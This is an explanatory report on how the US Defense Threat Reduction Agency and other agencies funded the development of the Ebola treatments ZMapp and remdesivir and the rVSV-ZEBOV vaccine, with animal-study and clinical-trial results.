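# Defense Threat Reduction Agency funding of medical countermeasures: ZMapp and remdesivir

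## The agencies that pay for biodefense drugs, and DTRA's first Ebola research (2003 to 2012)

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), established in October 1998, is the part of the US Department of Defense that works against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It funds research on medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Two of the drugs it helped to fund became widely known. ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, was given to a small number of Ebola patients during the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016. Army scientists tested remdesivir, an antiviral from the company Gilead Sciences, against Ebola years before doctors gave it to people with COVID-19. Because DTRA was one of several funders of both drugs, working out its share requires knowing who the others were.

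### Why the military pays for Ebola drugs

Ebola and Marburg viruses are filoviruses, a family that causes hemorrhagic fever and has killed as many as 90 percent of patients in some outbreaks. They cause natural epidemics, but the US government also classes them as Category A bioterrorism agents, a high-priority group, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Maj. Gen. John Horner, then DTRA's deputy director, told the Pentagon reporter Pellerin (2014) that deadly pathogens count as weapons of mass destruction and are therefore his agency's responsibility. A 2009 Pentagon memo added emerging infectious diseases to the chemical and biological defense mission, according to a separate article by Pellerin (2014).

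The aim is nonetheless military. In *Biodefense in the Pandemic Era* (2020), Hone, Taylor and colleagues, all DTRA scientists, described their department's job as developing products that let troops keep fighting under chemical and biological threat.

Companies had little reason to develop Ebola drugs on their own. *A Test of Medical Readiness* (Christopher, 2017) reports more than 28,000 cases in the West African epidemic, ten times the total of all earlier outbreaks. That implies fewer than about 3,000 known patients in the almost four decades before it, most of them in poor countries. Christopher, a medical officer in the defense program, wrote that private investors and drug companies had put very little into Ebola before 2014. Defense Industry Daily's *DTRA Researching Hemorrhagic Fever Anti-Viral Compounds* (2010) cited $100 million as a common estimate of the minimum cost of getting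 a drug approved. The government is almost the only customer, and GHTC's *Advancing R&D for global health security*, a fact sheet from a coalition that lobbies for such research, attributes the existence of a market to bulk government purchases.

Another obstacle is that work with live Ebola virus requires a laboratory with Biosafety Level 4, the highest grade of containment, and few companies have one. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, has the only one in the Department of Defense, according to BIO's *About the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases*. A small firm with a promising antibody has to take it to USAMRIID or a similar laboratory for testing.

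### Who holds the money at each stage

The health department's preparedness office, ASPR (2026), acknowledges that no federal agency can take a countermeasure through every stage of development alone. Responsibility for funding passes from one agency to another at least once, and usually more than once.

Early research, where someone finds a molecule that seems to work, has two main federal funders. The military funder is the Joint Science and Technology Office for Chemical and Biological Defense (JSTO), which is part of DTRA. The civilian funder, which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Both fund companies, universities and government laboratories, and they often support the same project.

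Animal tests follow, first in rodents and then in monkeys. USAMRIID does much of this testing for Ebola. The institute belongs to the Army's medical research command, not to DTRA, but it is also JSTO's lead military medical laboratory. DTRA, NIAID, or both may therefore fund its studies. A paper's acknowledgements are a better guide to who funded the work than the name of the laboratory.

If the monkeys survive, development becomes more expensive, because the developer has to manufacture the drug to pharmaceutical standards and file an investigational new drug application with the FDA before giving it to people. The Joint Program Executive Office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense (JPEO), a defense office separate from DTRA, takes products the military wants through this later development. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), in the health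 department, does the same for civilian needs and sometimes buys the finished product. In practice the stages overlap. According to Christopher, JPEO's medical project office worked with JSTO, NIAID and BARDA on an Ebola vaccine for more than ten years. DTRA's *Getting Smarter for New Warfighter Countermeasures* (2017) describes JSTO, USAMRIID and JPEO working together on remdesivir.

Human trials first test safety in a few volunteers and ideally end with a comparison large enough to show whether the drug works. NIAID, BARDA, JPEO or the company may pay for them. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug.

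For many biodefense drugs that last comparison is impossible, because researchers cannot infect people with a lethal virus and natural outbreaks are rare and short. The FDA's Animal Rule, in force since 2002, lets animal studies stand in for human efficacy trials that would be unethical or infeasible. It sets four conditions:

- Scientists must understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
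- The drug must work in more than one animal species, or in a single species that is a well-established model for the human disease.
- The animal result must correspond to the benefit sought in people, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and in people must be good enough to choose a human dose.

The rule still requires safety trials in people. Defense agencies spend so much on monkey studies because, under the rule, those studies may become the main evidence that a drug works.

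DTRA directs only some of the money that passes through it. JSTO chooses and manages science and technology projects. DTRA also administers funds for the rest of the chemical and biological defense program, including later development and purchasing that other offices run. For fiscal 2017, *Defense Threat Reduction Agency*, an unofficial web compilation, puts the science money that DTRA executed at $361 million and the money it only managed at $833 million. The source is weak, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but adding the two together would give about three times the research budget that DTRA controlled.

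*Decades of Investment in Biodefense Yield Potential Ebola Treatments* (2014), a December photo caption on the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, gives the best-known figure for DTRA's spending in this field: more than $300 million since 2003 on countermeasures against hemorrhagic fever viruses. Pellerin opened a DoD News article of the same date with the same sentence. The total is not broken down by product or year, and it includes vaccines as well as drugs. DTRA was then paying BioProtection Systems, a subsidiary of NewLink Genetics, to develop one of the two leading Ebola vaccines. The amount spent on antibodies is unknown, but Erin Reichert, a division chief at DTRA, told Pellerin that the agency, USAMRIID and NIAID had made only "a small investment" in the question of antibodies, so their early share was probably tiny.

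### How antibodies treat an infection, and why few expected them to work on Ebola

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind to a particular site on a foreign substance. A patient who has not yet made enough of them can be given antibodies from another source. This treatment, called passive immunotherapy, dates to the work of Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato in 1890. The antibodies can come from a recovered patient, an immunized animal, or cultured cells or plants that produce copies of one chosen antibody, known as a monoclonal antibody.

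Antibodies in the blood can neutralize a virus by binding to it so that it cannot enter cells. They can also bind to viral proteins on the surface of infected cells, marking those cells for destruction by the immune system. *Cell-targeting antibodies in immunity to Ebola* (Schmaljohn and Lewis, 2016) argues that virologists had paid too much attention to neutralization. An antibody that kills infected cells early can work without preventing any infection, because each infected cell releases fewer new virus particles and the reduction compounds over several rounds of replication.

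For Ebola, the record up to 2007 was discouraging. During the 1995 outbreak in Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, eight patients received blood plasma from survivors and seven lived. But they were treated 4 to 15 days after symptoms began, and *Post-exposure treatment of Ebola virus using passive immunotherapy* (Chippaux, Boyer and Alagón, 2015) reports that specialists did not consider the result conclusive because the group was so small and uneven. Some of the patients treated late may have been recovering anyway.

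Researchers next tested KZ52, a monoclonal antibody from a human survivor that neutralized the virus strongly and fully protected guinea pigs. In *Neutralizing Antibody Fails to Impact the Course of Ebola Virus Infection* (2007), Oswald, Geisbert and colleagues gave it to four rhesus macaques at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one day before infection and again four days after. It failed to protect them, even though having the antibody in place before the virus arrived made this an easier test than treating a patient. Other antibodies had also worked in rodents but failed to save monkeys, and the 2012 review *Potential Vaccines and Post-Exposure Treatments for Filovirus Infections* raises the further concern that some antibodies seemed to enhance filovirus infection in laboratory dishes.

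Accounts differ on how far the field gave up on antibodies. John Dye, a USAMRIID virologist, said in 2012 that filovirus researchers had disregarded them for nearly a decade. Schmaljohn and Lewis recall only a brief pause among the enthusiasts. Reichert told Pellerin that from about 2007, DTRA funded researchers at USAMRIID while NIAID made small-business grants to Mapp Biopharmaceutical, a San Diego company, to settle whether antibodies could work at all.

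### The monkey studies of 2012

Dye and his colleagues went back to the older method. They took blood from macaques that had survived filovirus infection, purified the antibodies and gave the concentrate to newly infected animals. The donors had received an experimental vaccine before their infection, as NEJM Clinician reported, and had very high antibody levels. This may partly explain why this transfer succeeded where earlier ones had not.

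The first experiment used Marburg virus. Three of five monkeys received antibodies 15 to 30 minutes after infection and again on days 4 and 8, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *IgG polyclonales contre Marburg et Ebola*. All three survived without any sign of disease. The team then waited 48 hours before giving the first dose to three monkeys with Ebola and three with Marburg. All six survived. In each group, two animals never looked ill and the third recovered from mild symptoms, according to USAMRIID's *Post-Exposure Antibody Treatment Protects Primates from Ebola, Marburg Viruses* (2012). Le Quotidien du Médecin counted four monkeys in the Ebola experiment, which leaves one untreated animal for comparison. The survival of all three treated monkeys was still persuasive evidence that antibodies could save monkeys from such a lethal virus.

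Evidence of DTRA's part in this study is indirect. USAMRIID's announcement of the result did not list funders, though it described the institute's standing role as JSTO's lead laboratory. Reichert described DTRA's funding at USAMRIID, then immediately named Dye's paper as one of those from the institute that changed researchers' minds.

However, serum from vaccinated monkeys was not a practical treatment for soldiers, because it would cost too much and raise regulatory problems. A usable drug needed monoclonal antibodies, and two groups were already combining several of them. In June 2012, *Successful treatment of Ebola virus-infected cynomolgus macaques with monoclonal antibodies* (Qiu et al., 2012) described a Canadian mixture of three antibodies. All four monkeys survived when treatment began 24 hours after infection, and two of four survived when it began at 48 hours.

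Olinger, Pettitt and colleagues (2012) reported the American mixture, MB-003, in October 2012 in *Delayed treatment of Ebola virus infection with plant-derived monoclonal antibodies provides protection*. The team, from USAMRIID, Mapp and the manufacturer Kentucky BioProcessing, started from three mouse antibodies that bind separate sites on the virus's surface protein and replaced the parts that a human immune system would treat as foreign. One of the three antibodies does not neutralize the virus.

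They made one version of the mixture in hamster ovary cells, the standard industrial method, and another in *Nicotiana benthamiana*, a relative of tobacco. The plants carried a genetic change that kept the sugar fucose off the antibodies. Antibodies without fucose bind more tightly to certain immune cells and should be better at getting infected cells killed. In mice the plant version was about three times as potent, so the monkeys received a third of the dose. The table gives the dose of each antibody in milligrams per kilogram and the amount of virus in plaque-forming units (PFU), a count of infectious particles.

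| Experiment | Virus (PFU) | Antibody source and dose | First treatment | Treated monkeys that survived | Controls that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 100 | Hamster cells, 50 | 1 hour | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Second pilot | 1,000 | Hamster cells, 50 | 1 hour | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 (shared) |
| Second pilot | 1,000 | Plants, 16.7 | 1 hour | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 (shared) |
| Main study | 1,000 | Plants, 16.7 | 24 hours | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
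| Main study | 1,000 | Plants, 16.7 | 48 hours | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The second pilot is hard to interpret because the one untreated monkey fell ill and then recovered. The main study is better evidence because it used a virus stock that had killed all six earlier control animals, and both of its own controls died on day 7. The four survivors had about 100,000 times less virus in their blood than the controls. The two treated animals that died outlived the controls, surviving until days 11 and 16. The study shows that treatment a day or two after infection can work, but groups of three monkeys are too small to give a good estimate of how often.

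The test also did not reproduce the treatment of a sick patient. Olinger and colleagues designed it to imitate an accident in which a laboratory worker pricks a finger with a contaminated needle and is treated soon afterwards, whereas most people with Ebola reach a clinic after symptoms begin.

Larry Zeitlin, Mapp's president, told the workshop recorded in *Challenges, Progress, and Opportunities* that the plants could yield about a kilogram of clinical-grade antibody a month. At the dose the monkeys received, a 70-kilogram adult would need four infusions of 3.5 grams each, or 14 grams in total, so a month's output would treat roughly 70 people.

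USAMRIID's *Ebola Antibody Treatment, Produced in Plants, Protects Monkeys from Lethal Disease* (2012) says that every animal treated at one hour survived, although only six of the seven did. It also credits NIH, DTRA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and a Pentagon program called the Transformational Medical Technologies Initiative with funding "this and related studies". In the paper's narrower acknowledgements, Olinger and colleagues thank NIAID for two grants and the Department of Defense for one, and describe a DTRA grant as partial support, without giving amounts. JPEO's reagents program made the virus stock, a standardized supply meant for animal studies that the FDA would accept.

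DTRA therefore did contribute to the early antibody work, but it shared that role and, by its own official's account, spent little. Reichert said DTRA and NIAID did not start "putting some dollars against the product" until 2012.

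## ZMapp and the West African Ebola epidemic (2013 to 2016)

In February 2013 JSTO awarded Mapp Biopharmaceutical a contract (HDTRA1-13-C-0018) to develop a mixture of antibodies against Ebola. Hone's *NVAC Brief*, a DTRA slide presentation from September 2014, gives the date of the award but not its value. A public notice DTRA issued about the contract that July gave no value either, so the size of the agency's best-documented commitment to ZMapp is unknown. When the contract began, Mapp's product was still MB-003, the mixture that had saved most of the monkeys treated a day or two after infection.

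### Treating monkeys that were already ill

The next experiment came closer to treating a patient. In *Therapeutic Intervention of Ebola Virus Infection in Rhesus Macaques* (2013), Pettitt, Zeitlin and colleagues infected nine monkeys and waited until each had a positive genetic test for the virus and an hour of fever at least 1.5°C above its normal temperature. That took between four and five days. Seven monkeys then received three infusions of MB-003, about three days apart. Of the two controls, one received salt solution and the other an antibody against HIV.

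Three of the seven treated monkeys survived, and both controls died. Because two controls are too few for a useful comparison, the team also compared the treated group with four earlier animals that had received the same virus stock. All four had died, and the difference in survival was statistically significant (p = 0.029).

The survivors, however, had less virus in their blood when treatment began. The two monkeys whose virus took longest to become detectable, 111 hours, both lived, and neither control had an infection that slow. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from milder infections rather than the drug. The four treated monkeys that died did so between days 8 and 12, hardly later than the controls, which died on days 7 and 11.

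DTRA was again a minority funder of this study. Pettitt and colleagues listed the same mix of funders as the 2012 study of MB-003, and the DTRA grant was separate from the new contract with Mapp. USAMRIID's *Experimental Ebola Treatment Protects Some Primates Even After Disease Symptoms Appear* (2013) describes a decade of government support for MB-003, some of it from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. DARPA had also funded development of the plant-based manufacturing method.

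### One American antibody and two Canadian ones

ZMAb, the Canadian mixture tested in 2012, came from the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, part of the Public Health Agency of Canada. Defyrus, a Toronto company, held the license. In 2013 Defyrus and Mapp's commercial arm, LeafBio, formed a joint venture to combine the two antibody programs.

The researchers tested antibodies from both mixtures in guinea pigs and monkeys to find the best combination. According to the 2025 review *Treatment of Ebola Virus Disease*, that combination, ZMapp, contained 13C6 from MB-003 and 2G4 and 4G7 from ZMAb. Two of ZMapp's three antibodies were therefore Canadian in origin, and Gary Kobinger of the Winnipeg laboratory led the selection.

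All three antibodies bind the glycoprotein, the protein on the virus's surface that it uses to enter cells. They attach in different places:

- 13C6, the USAMRIID antibody, binds the glycan cap, a sugar-coated section near the top that covers the part of the protein that grips the cell's receptor. It neutralizes the virus only weakly but still protects animals. *Development and Structural Analysis of Antibody Therapeutics for Filoviruses* associates antibodies of this type with a stronger ability to recruit other parts of the immune system.
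- 2G4 and 4G7, the Canadian antibodies, bind near the base of the protein and neutralize the virus. Audet, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Molecular Characterization of the Monoclonal Antibodies Composing ZMAb*, found that their sequences differ enough to suggest that they arose independently.

ZMapp contains the same antibodies as the Canadian mixture, except that 13C6 replaces 1H3. Both antibodies bind the glycan cap, but 13C6 binds it about ten times as tightly, which may explain why ZMapp worked better.

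USAMRIID (2016) credits the antibody 13C6 to three of its former scientists, Mary Kate Hart, Alan Schmaljohn and Julie Wilson. They injected mice with the gene for the glycoprotein, then fused the animals' antibody-producing cells with cancer cells. Each fused cell kept dividing and made a single type of antibody, which the team could screen.

The Army licensed the antibody to Mapp in October 2009. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Zmapp Therapeutic Monoclonal Antibody Cocktail* (2016), if the drug earned Mapp an FDA voucher for faster review of another product, the license required the company to auction the voucher within a year and share the proceeds with the Army. Companies can receive these vouchers when the FDA approves their drugs for certain tropical diseases. A similar voucher, from a different FDA program for children's diseases, sold for $350 million. The FDA never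 approved ZMapp, so Mapp did not receive a voucher for it.

### Growing the drug in plants

Kentucky BioProcessing made the antibodies in *Nicotiana benthamiana*, the tobacco relative it had used for MB-003. Pettitt and colleagues described the process for the earlier mixture:

1. Workers grew the plants indoors for 24 to 26 days.
2. They turned the plants upside down in a liquid containing *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that transfers genes into plant cells. Here it carried the genes for one antibody.
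3. They applied a vacuum for two minutes to draw the liquid into the leaves.
4. The plants made the antibody for seven days, after which workers ground up the leaves and extracted it.
5. They purified each antibody separately, filtered out any microbes and froze it. The final treatment combined all three in equal amounts.

Barry Bratcher, the company's chief operating officer, said in 2013 that it could produce the proteins in two weeks and at much lower cost than other methods. The plants did not need a permanent copy of the antibody gene, so a new antibody did not require breeding a new line of plants. However quickly the company could make each batch, the supply still depended on how many batches had been ordered.

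### Eighteen survivors out of eighteen

*Reversion of advanced Ebola virus disease in nonhuman primates with ZMapp* (Qiu, Wong and colleagues, 2014) reported the strongest animal result for any Ebola treatment up to then. Eighteen infected rhesus macaques received three infusions of 50 milligrams per kilogram, three days apart, in groups of six that started treatment 3, 4 or 5 days after infection. All 18 survived, while the three controls died.

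NEJM Clinician noted that almost all the animals had signs of infection by their first dose. Even those with bleeding or raised liver enzymes recovered. By day 21 the researchers could no longer detect virus in any treated monkey. Thomas Geisbert, a co-author of the 2007 study in which the antibody KZ52 had failed, called the work a "monumental achievement" in a commentary quoted by R&D World.

The survival of every treated monkey, at all three treatment start times, was much better evidence than three survivors out of seven. The groups were small, but a weak drug would be very unlikely to produce that result. The monkeys had been infected with a strain from the 1995 Kikwit outbreak. The evidence that ZMapp would also work against the strain then spreading in West Africa came from laboratory tests. The paper appeared at the end of August 2014, after doctors had given the drug to people.

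### The emergency of 2014

The epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 22 July 2014 DTRA published a contracting notice, *MB-2003* (2014), announcing that it intended to add two tasks to Mapp's contract without seeking other bids. Mapp would prepare and submit the investigational new drug application for ZMapp and make enough of the drug, to clinical manufacturing standards, for a first safety trial. DTRA would cover the costs and pay a fixed fee. It cited promising results from the work already under way and expected Mapp to finish within the contract's existing 12-month term.

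DTRA was thus preparing to take ZMapp into human trials before the drug became famous. Emergency use began almost at once, before those trials could start. In August, according to USAMRIID, two American medical missionaries in Liberia, the physician Kent Brantly and the aid worker Nancy Writebol, received ZMapp and flew to the United States for further care. Brantly improved after one dose, and Writebol recovered after two.

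*Plant-based vaccines against viruses* reports that five more patients received the drug and two of them died. The supply had run out by late August. BioPharma Dive reported that Mapp had given its stock free to American, Spanish and Liberian health workers. The choice of patients drew criticism because the first doses had gone to Americans and a European, while most of the sick were West African.

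*Plant-based vaccines against viruses* also shows why so few people could receive ZMapp. At the monkeys' dose, a 70-kilogram adult needs 10.5 grams of antibody over three infusions. Producing that much takes 105 kilograms of plants at a good yield of 100 milligrams of antibody per kilogram. The kilogram a month that Mapp had described in 2013 was production capacity, not a stockpile. DTRA had announced only in late July that it intended to buy trial-grade ZMapp.

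Larger sums came from the health department. In early September, BARDA gave Mapp an 18-month contract worth $24.9 million (BioCentury, *HHS awards $24.9M to Mapp*, 2014). BARDA could extend it to $42.3 million, according to CenterWatch's *HHS contracts with Mapp Biopharmaceutical to develop ZMapp for Ebola*. The money was for manufacturing, better yields and the studies needed for FDA approval. In its announcement, the department credited DTRA and NIAID with supporting the initial work. Nicole Lurie, the assistant secretary for preparedness, cautioned that "we still have very limited data on its safety and efficacy."

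Hone set out the new division of labor that month. JSTO would pay for efficacy studies in monkeys. BARDA would handle all manufacturing for clinical trials, and NIAID would do the remaining laboratory work for the FDA filing and run the first trial. DTRA had proposed in July to pay for work on the filing and the trial supply, but within about two months both jobs had largely moved to the health agencies. DTRA's July notice is therefore not good evidence that it ended up paying for either.

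To ease the shortage, DTRA planned a monkey study for October to test whether fewer doses would be enough, which would let each batch treat more patients. It was also looking for ways to get more antibody from each plant, and the agencies were considering producing it in cell cultures as well as in plants.

### DTRA and the vaccine that won approval

DTRA's other large contribution in 2014 was to a vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV. The vaccine is a weakened animal virus, vesicular stomatitis virus, whose surface protein scientists replaced with Ebola's. The immune system learns to recognize the Ebola protein without exposure to the Ebola virus.

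This product also came from Canada, where scientists at the Winnipeg laboratory created it. Merck says a Canadian defense research program provided a significant part of the money to develop it further. In 2010 the Public Health Agency of Canada licensed it to BioProtection Systems, the NewLink Genetics subsidiary. According to Hone, a single dose protected all the monkeys when given before infection and half when given on the day of infection.

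On 5 August 2014, NewLink Genetics (2014) announced a DTRA contract for the toxicology studies required before human trials and for making the vaccine for those trials. DTRA also asked the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research to run a human trial and develop a laboratory test for it. The U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *Ebola Vaccine Appears Effective, WRAIR Publishes Findings in NEJM* gives the combined results from Walter Reed and a parallel NIAID trial. Of 52 volunteers, 40 received the vaccine and 12 received a placebo. Within two weeks, 37 of the 40 had the intended antibodies, and by day 28 all 40 did. The results helped researchers choose the dose for a large trial in West Africa.

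NewLink continued to receive federal money after Merck licensed the vaccine in November 2014. Merck (2015) announced the first BARDA award below, and CIDRAP's *BARDA exercises $18 million option for Ebola vaccine* covers the two awards from autumn 2015.

| Announced | Funder | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | DTRA | $1.0 million, with more to be negotiated | Toxicology studies and vaccine for trials |
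| February 2015 | BARDA | $30 million | Manufacturing and a 330-person trial |
| September 2015 | DTRA | $8.1 million, plus options of $5.2 million | Further development, including safety studies in rural populations |
| October 2015 | BARDA | $18 million option | Further development |

NewLink Genetics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2015, reports that the BARDA and DTRA contracts for the two years totaled $67.0 million. The announced DTRA awards total $9.1 million, excluding options. If BARDA's $18 million was in addition to its first $30 million, about $10 million of the total is unexplained, and some of it may be the additional funding that DTRA had left open as a possibility in August 2014. In that case, DTRA's share was probably between $9 million and $19 million, well below BARDA's.

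In July 2015, interim results from a trial in Guinea indicated that the vaccine protected people within about ten days. The FDA approved it as Ervebo in December 2019. DTRA paid for steps that had to come before the first human trials, when speed mattered, but it did not invent the vaccine or pay for most of its development.

### The trial that ended too soon

By early 2015, several patients had survived after taking ZMapp. When NIAID and the Liberian government launched a randomized trial of the drug, PREVAIL II, Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, said it was impossible to know whether ZMapp had helped earlier patients because they had not received it within a trial (Fierce Biotech, *Liberia-U.S. Clinical Research Partnership Opens Trial to Test Ebola Treatments*).

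The investigators randomly assigned patients to receive the standard care of the time, either alone or with three infusions of ZMapp at the dose used in monkeys. They balanced the groups by country and by the amount of virus in the blood. Standard care generally included intravenous fluids and correction of blood chemistry, and in Guinea it also included favipiravir, an antiviral pill. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

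They planned for 200 patients but enrolled only 72, in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea and the United States, because the epidemic was ending. The results cover 71 of them:

| | Standard care plus ZMapp | Standard care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 36 | 35 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 8 (22%) | 13 (37%) |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 11 (31%) | 13 (37%) |

The investigators had decided in advance to declare ZMapp effective only if the data showed at least a 97.5 percent probability that adding it was better than standard care alone. The probability was 91.2 percent. A conventional analysis was also inconclusive. Mortality was 15 percentage points lower with ZMapp, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 36 points lower to 7 points higher, so the data were compatible with either a large benefit or slight harm.

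The trial's early end affected the result. By a rough calculation, the same death rates in 200 patients would have raised the probability to about 99 percent, enough to meet the trial's threshold, though nobody knows whether those rates would have held.

The ZMapp trial was the only randomized trial of an Ebola treatment from the epidemic. *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*, a 2019 systematic review, rated its overall risk of bias as low. The investigators attributed one serious adverse event, a case of high blood pressure, to the infusion.

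Seven of the eight deaths in the ZMapp group came before the second infusion (AFP, 2016). These patients may plausibly have started treatment too late for the drug to help. However, it would be a mistake to count only patients who lived long enough for a second dose, since the sickest patients in the control group also died early. The delay could also help explain why people did less well than monkeys. The monkeys received their first dose no more than five days after infection. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease* reports that the trial's patients had already been ill for an average of 4.2 days, and they had carried the virus for some time before that.

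Official praise for ZMapp went well beyond this evidence. In April 2016 the Federal Laboratory Consortium, a network that promotes the transfer of government inventions to industry, honored the Army's license to Mapp. After describing the cases of Brantly and Writebol in its award text, the Consortium wrote that "ZMapp saved their lives." USAMRIID, announcing the same award, wrote only that one patient improved and the other recovered after treatment.

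USAMRIID's wording is the defensible one. In PREVAIL II, 63 percent of patients survived without ZMapp. At that rate, Brantly and Writebol would have had about a 40 percent chance of both surviving without it, and two or three of the first seven patients would have been expected to die. Two did. ZMapp may well have helped some of them, but their recoveries cannot prove that it did. The award text also omits Canada's two antibodies and DTRA's funding.

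BARDA still thought ZMapp was worth pursuing. Mapp Biopharmaceutical's *MappBio Announces Contracts with BARDA for ZMapp and Additional Filovirus Medical Countermeasures* (2017) describes a new contract of about $46 million to take the drug to FDA approval, with options for another $297 million. Mapp was then offering ZMapp outside trials to patients in the United States and the three West African countries under an FDA expanded access program. *Safeguarding against Ebola* (2018) reports that specialists widely regarded it as part of standard care. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* recounts that they stopped after the PALM trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about half of the patients given ZMapp died, compared with roughly a third of those given either of two newer antibody drugs.

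## Remdesivir as an Ebola drug (2009 to 2019)

Like ZMapp, remdesivir did worse than the newer antibodies in the PALM trial, but it had a different origin. Gilead Sciences made the first version as a commercial antiviral and was not looking for an Ebola treatment at the time.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Biomedical Research* (2021) gives the fullest account of each organization's role in developing remdesivir. Gilead first made remdesivir's parent compound, GS-441524, in March 2009 while looking for drugs to treat viral hepatitis and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In 2013 it isolated remdesivir, then known as GS-5734, which is a modified form of GS-441524.

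Federal scientists became involved in February 2013, when Gilead agreed to supply compounds to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Gilead sent three, including the parent, for tests against the Nipah and Hendra viruses. In 2014, during the West African epidemic, CDC scientists proposed trying the parent against Ebola and found that it worked in cell cultures. Gilead had not told them what the compounds were. The collaboration later grew to 73 compounds, including remdesivir.

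USAMRIID signed its own agreement with Gilead in September 2014. It screened more than 1,000 of the company's compounds against several viruses in cell cultures, then tested the most promising, including remdesivir, in monkeys. Gilead chose the compounds that both laboratories tested.

The early Ebola finding depended partly on the choice of cells. In *Therapeutic Efficacy of the Small Molecule GS-5734 against Ebola Virus*, Warren, Jordan and colleagues (2016) reported that the parent compound inhibited the virus in both cell types used at CDC. In the three used at USAMRIID, it failed to halve infection even at the highest concentration reported. Remdesivir worked in all five, but the parent compound might have seemed useless if researchers had first tested it in the USAMRIID cells.

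### How remdesivir stops the virus from copying itself

Ebola carries its genes as RNA and copies them with an enzyme called a polymerase, which joins four kinds of building block into a chain. One is adenosine triphosphate (ATP), adenosine with three phosphate groups attached. Remdesivir's parent compound resembles adenosine but has an added chemical group that makes it act more selectively on viral polymerases.

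To work, the parent needs three phosphates of its own, and cells are slow to add the first. Remdesivir is a prodrug, a compound that the body converts into the active drug, and it already carries that first phosphate. Hickman, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *The development of broad-spectrum antiviral medical countermeasures to treat viral hemorrhagic fevers*, describe the sequence:

1. Chemical groups attached to the phosphate let remdesivir diffuse into the cell.
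2. Enzymes inside the cell cut those groups away, leaving the parent compound with one phosphate.
3. Other enzymes add two more phosphates, producing the active triphosphate.
4. The viral polymerase mistakes the triphosphate for ATP and builds it into a new RNA chain.
5. The polymerase adds about five more building blocks and then stops, leaving an incomplete copy.

Because of its built-in phosphate, remdesivir produced up to 30 times as much triphosphate as its parent did in human macrophages, a type of immune cell that Ebola infects. The evidence for the last two steps was indirect in 2016. Isolating Ebola's polymerase had proved difficult, so Warren and colleagues used the RSV polymerase, which has a similar active site. The triphosphate cut short the RNA chains that the RSV enzyme made, but it did not inhibit the two human RNA polymerases they tested.

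Remdesivir disappears quickly from the blood. In monkeys its half-life was about 23 minutes, but the triphosphate inside blood cells had a half-life of 14 hours, long enough for one infusion a day.

Mice were of little use for testing remdesivir because many rodents have high levels of a blood enzyme that breaks the drug down before it can reach infected cells. The researchers therefore tested it in monkeys without first doing the rodent studies that had preceded the antibody trials. That made access to USAMRIID's high-containment animal laboratory especially valuable to Gilead.

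### What "100 percent survival" means

Warren and colleagues infected 36 rhesus macaques with the same Kikwit strain of Ebola that other researchers had used to test ZMapp. They randomly assigned the animals to groups of six. The staff who gave the injections and judged the animals' health did not know which animals got the drug. Treatment was one intravenous dose a day for 12 days, and the main outcome was survival to day 28.

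The first part of the study tested a dose of 3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and deaths in both treated groups suggested that this was too low. The second part tested higher doses. The control group consisted of six untreated animals, three from each part.

| Daily dose (mg/kg) | First treatment | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | Not applicable | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Day 0, within 90 minutes of infection | 2 of 6 |
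| 3 | Day 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 10 once, then 3 | Day 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 10 once, then 3 | Day 3 | 6 of 6 |
| 10 | Day 3 | 6 of 6 |

The survival count for the fourth group comes from the virus measurements for individual animals, which stop early for four of the six. The same method reproduces the published totals for the other groups.

The headline result of complete survival therefore covers only the two groups that started treatment on day 3. Across all five treated groups, 20 of 30 monkeys survived. The drug clearly had an effect, since every control died and all the treated groups had less virus in their blood by day 4.

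The results are also odd because later treatment appeared to work better. With the same dosing schedule, two of six monkeys survived when treatment began on day 2, and six of six survived when it began on day 3. The delay is unlikely to have helped. Warren and colleagues attributed the gap to natural variation under a dose that was still too low, and the difference in survival was not statistically significant. If they are right, the day 3 result was partly luck, and the combined survival rate of 8 of 12 is a better estimate for that schedule.

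The group that received 10 milligrams daily provides stronger evidence. On days 5 and 7, four of its six monkeys had too little virus in their blood to measure reliably, while the controls averaged more than a billion copies of viral RNA per milliliter. In an earlier draft of the paper, Warren and colleagues wrote that three of the six never showed signs of disease and the others had only mild, brief illness. All six survived, but with so few animals, that result is statistically compatible with a true survival rate as low as 54 percent.

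These monkeys were also at an early stage of infection, and only two of the six had detectable virus when treatment began. A later USAMRIID and Gilead experiment came closer to treating a sick patient. Zumbrun, Garvey and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized, Blinded, Vehicle-Controlled Dose-Ranging Study to Evaluate and Characterize Remdesivir Efficacy*, started treatment on day 4, when all 30 macaques had measurable virus and 26 had a fever.

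| First dose, then daily dose (mg/kg) | Survived to day 42 |
|---|---|
| None (controls) | 1 of 7 |
| 5, then 2.5 | 6 of 8 |
| 10, then 5 | 7 of 8 |
| 20, then 10 | 5 of 7 |

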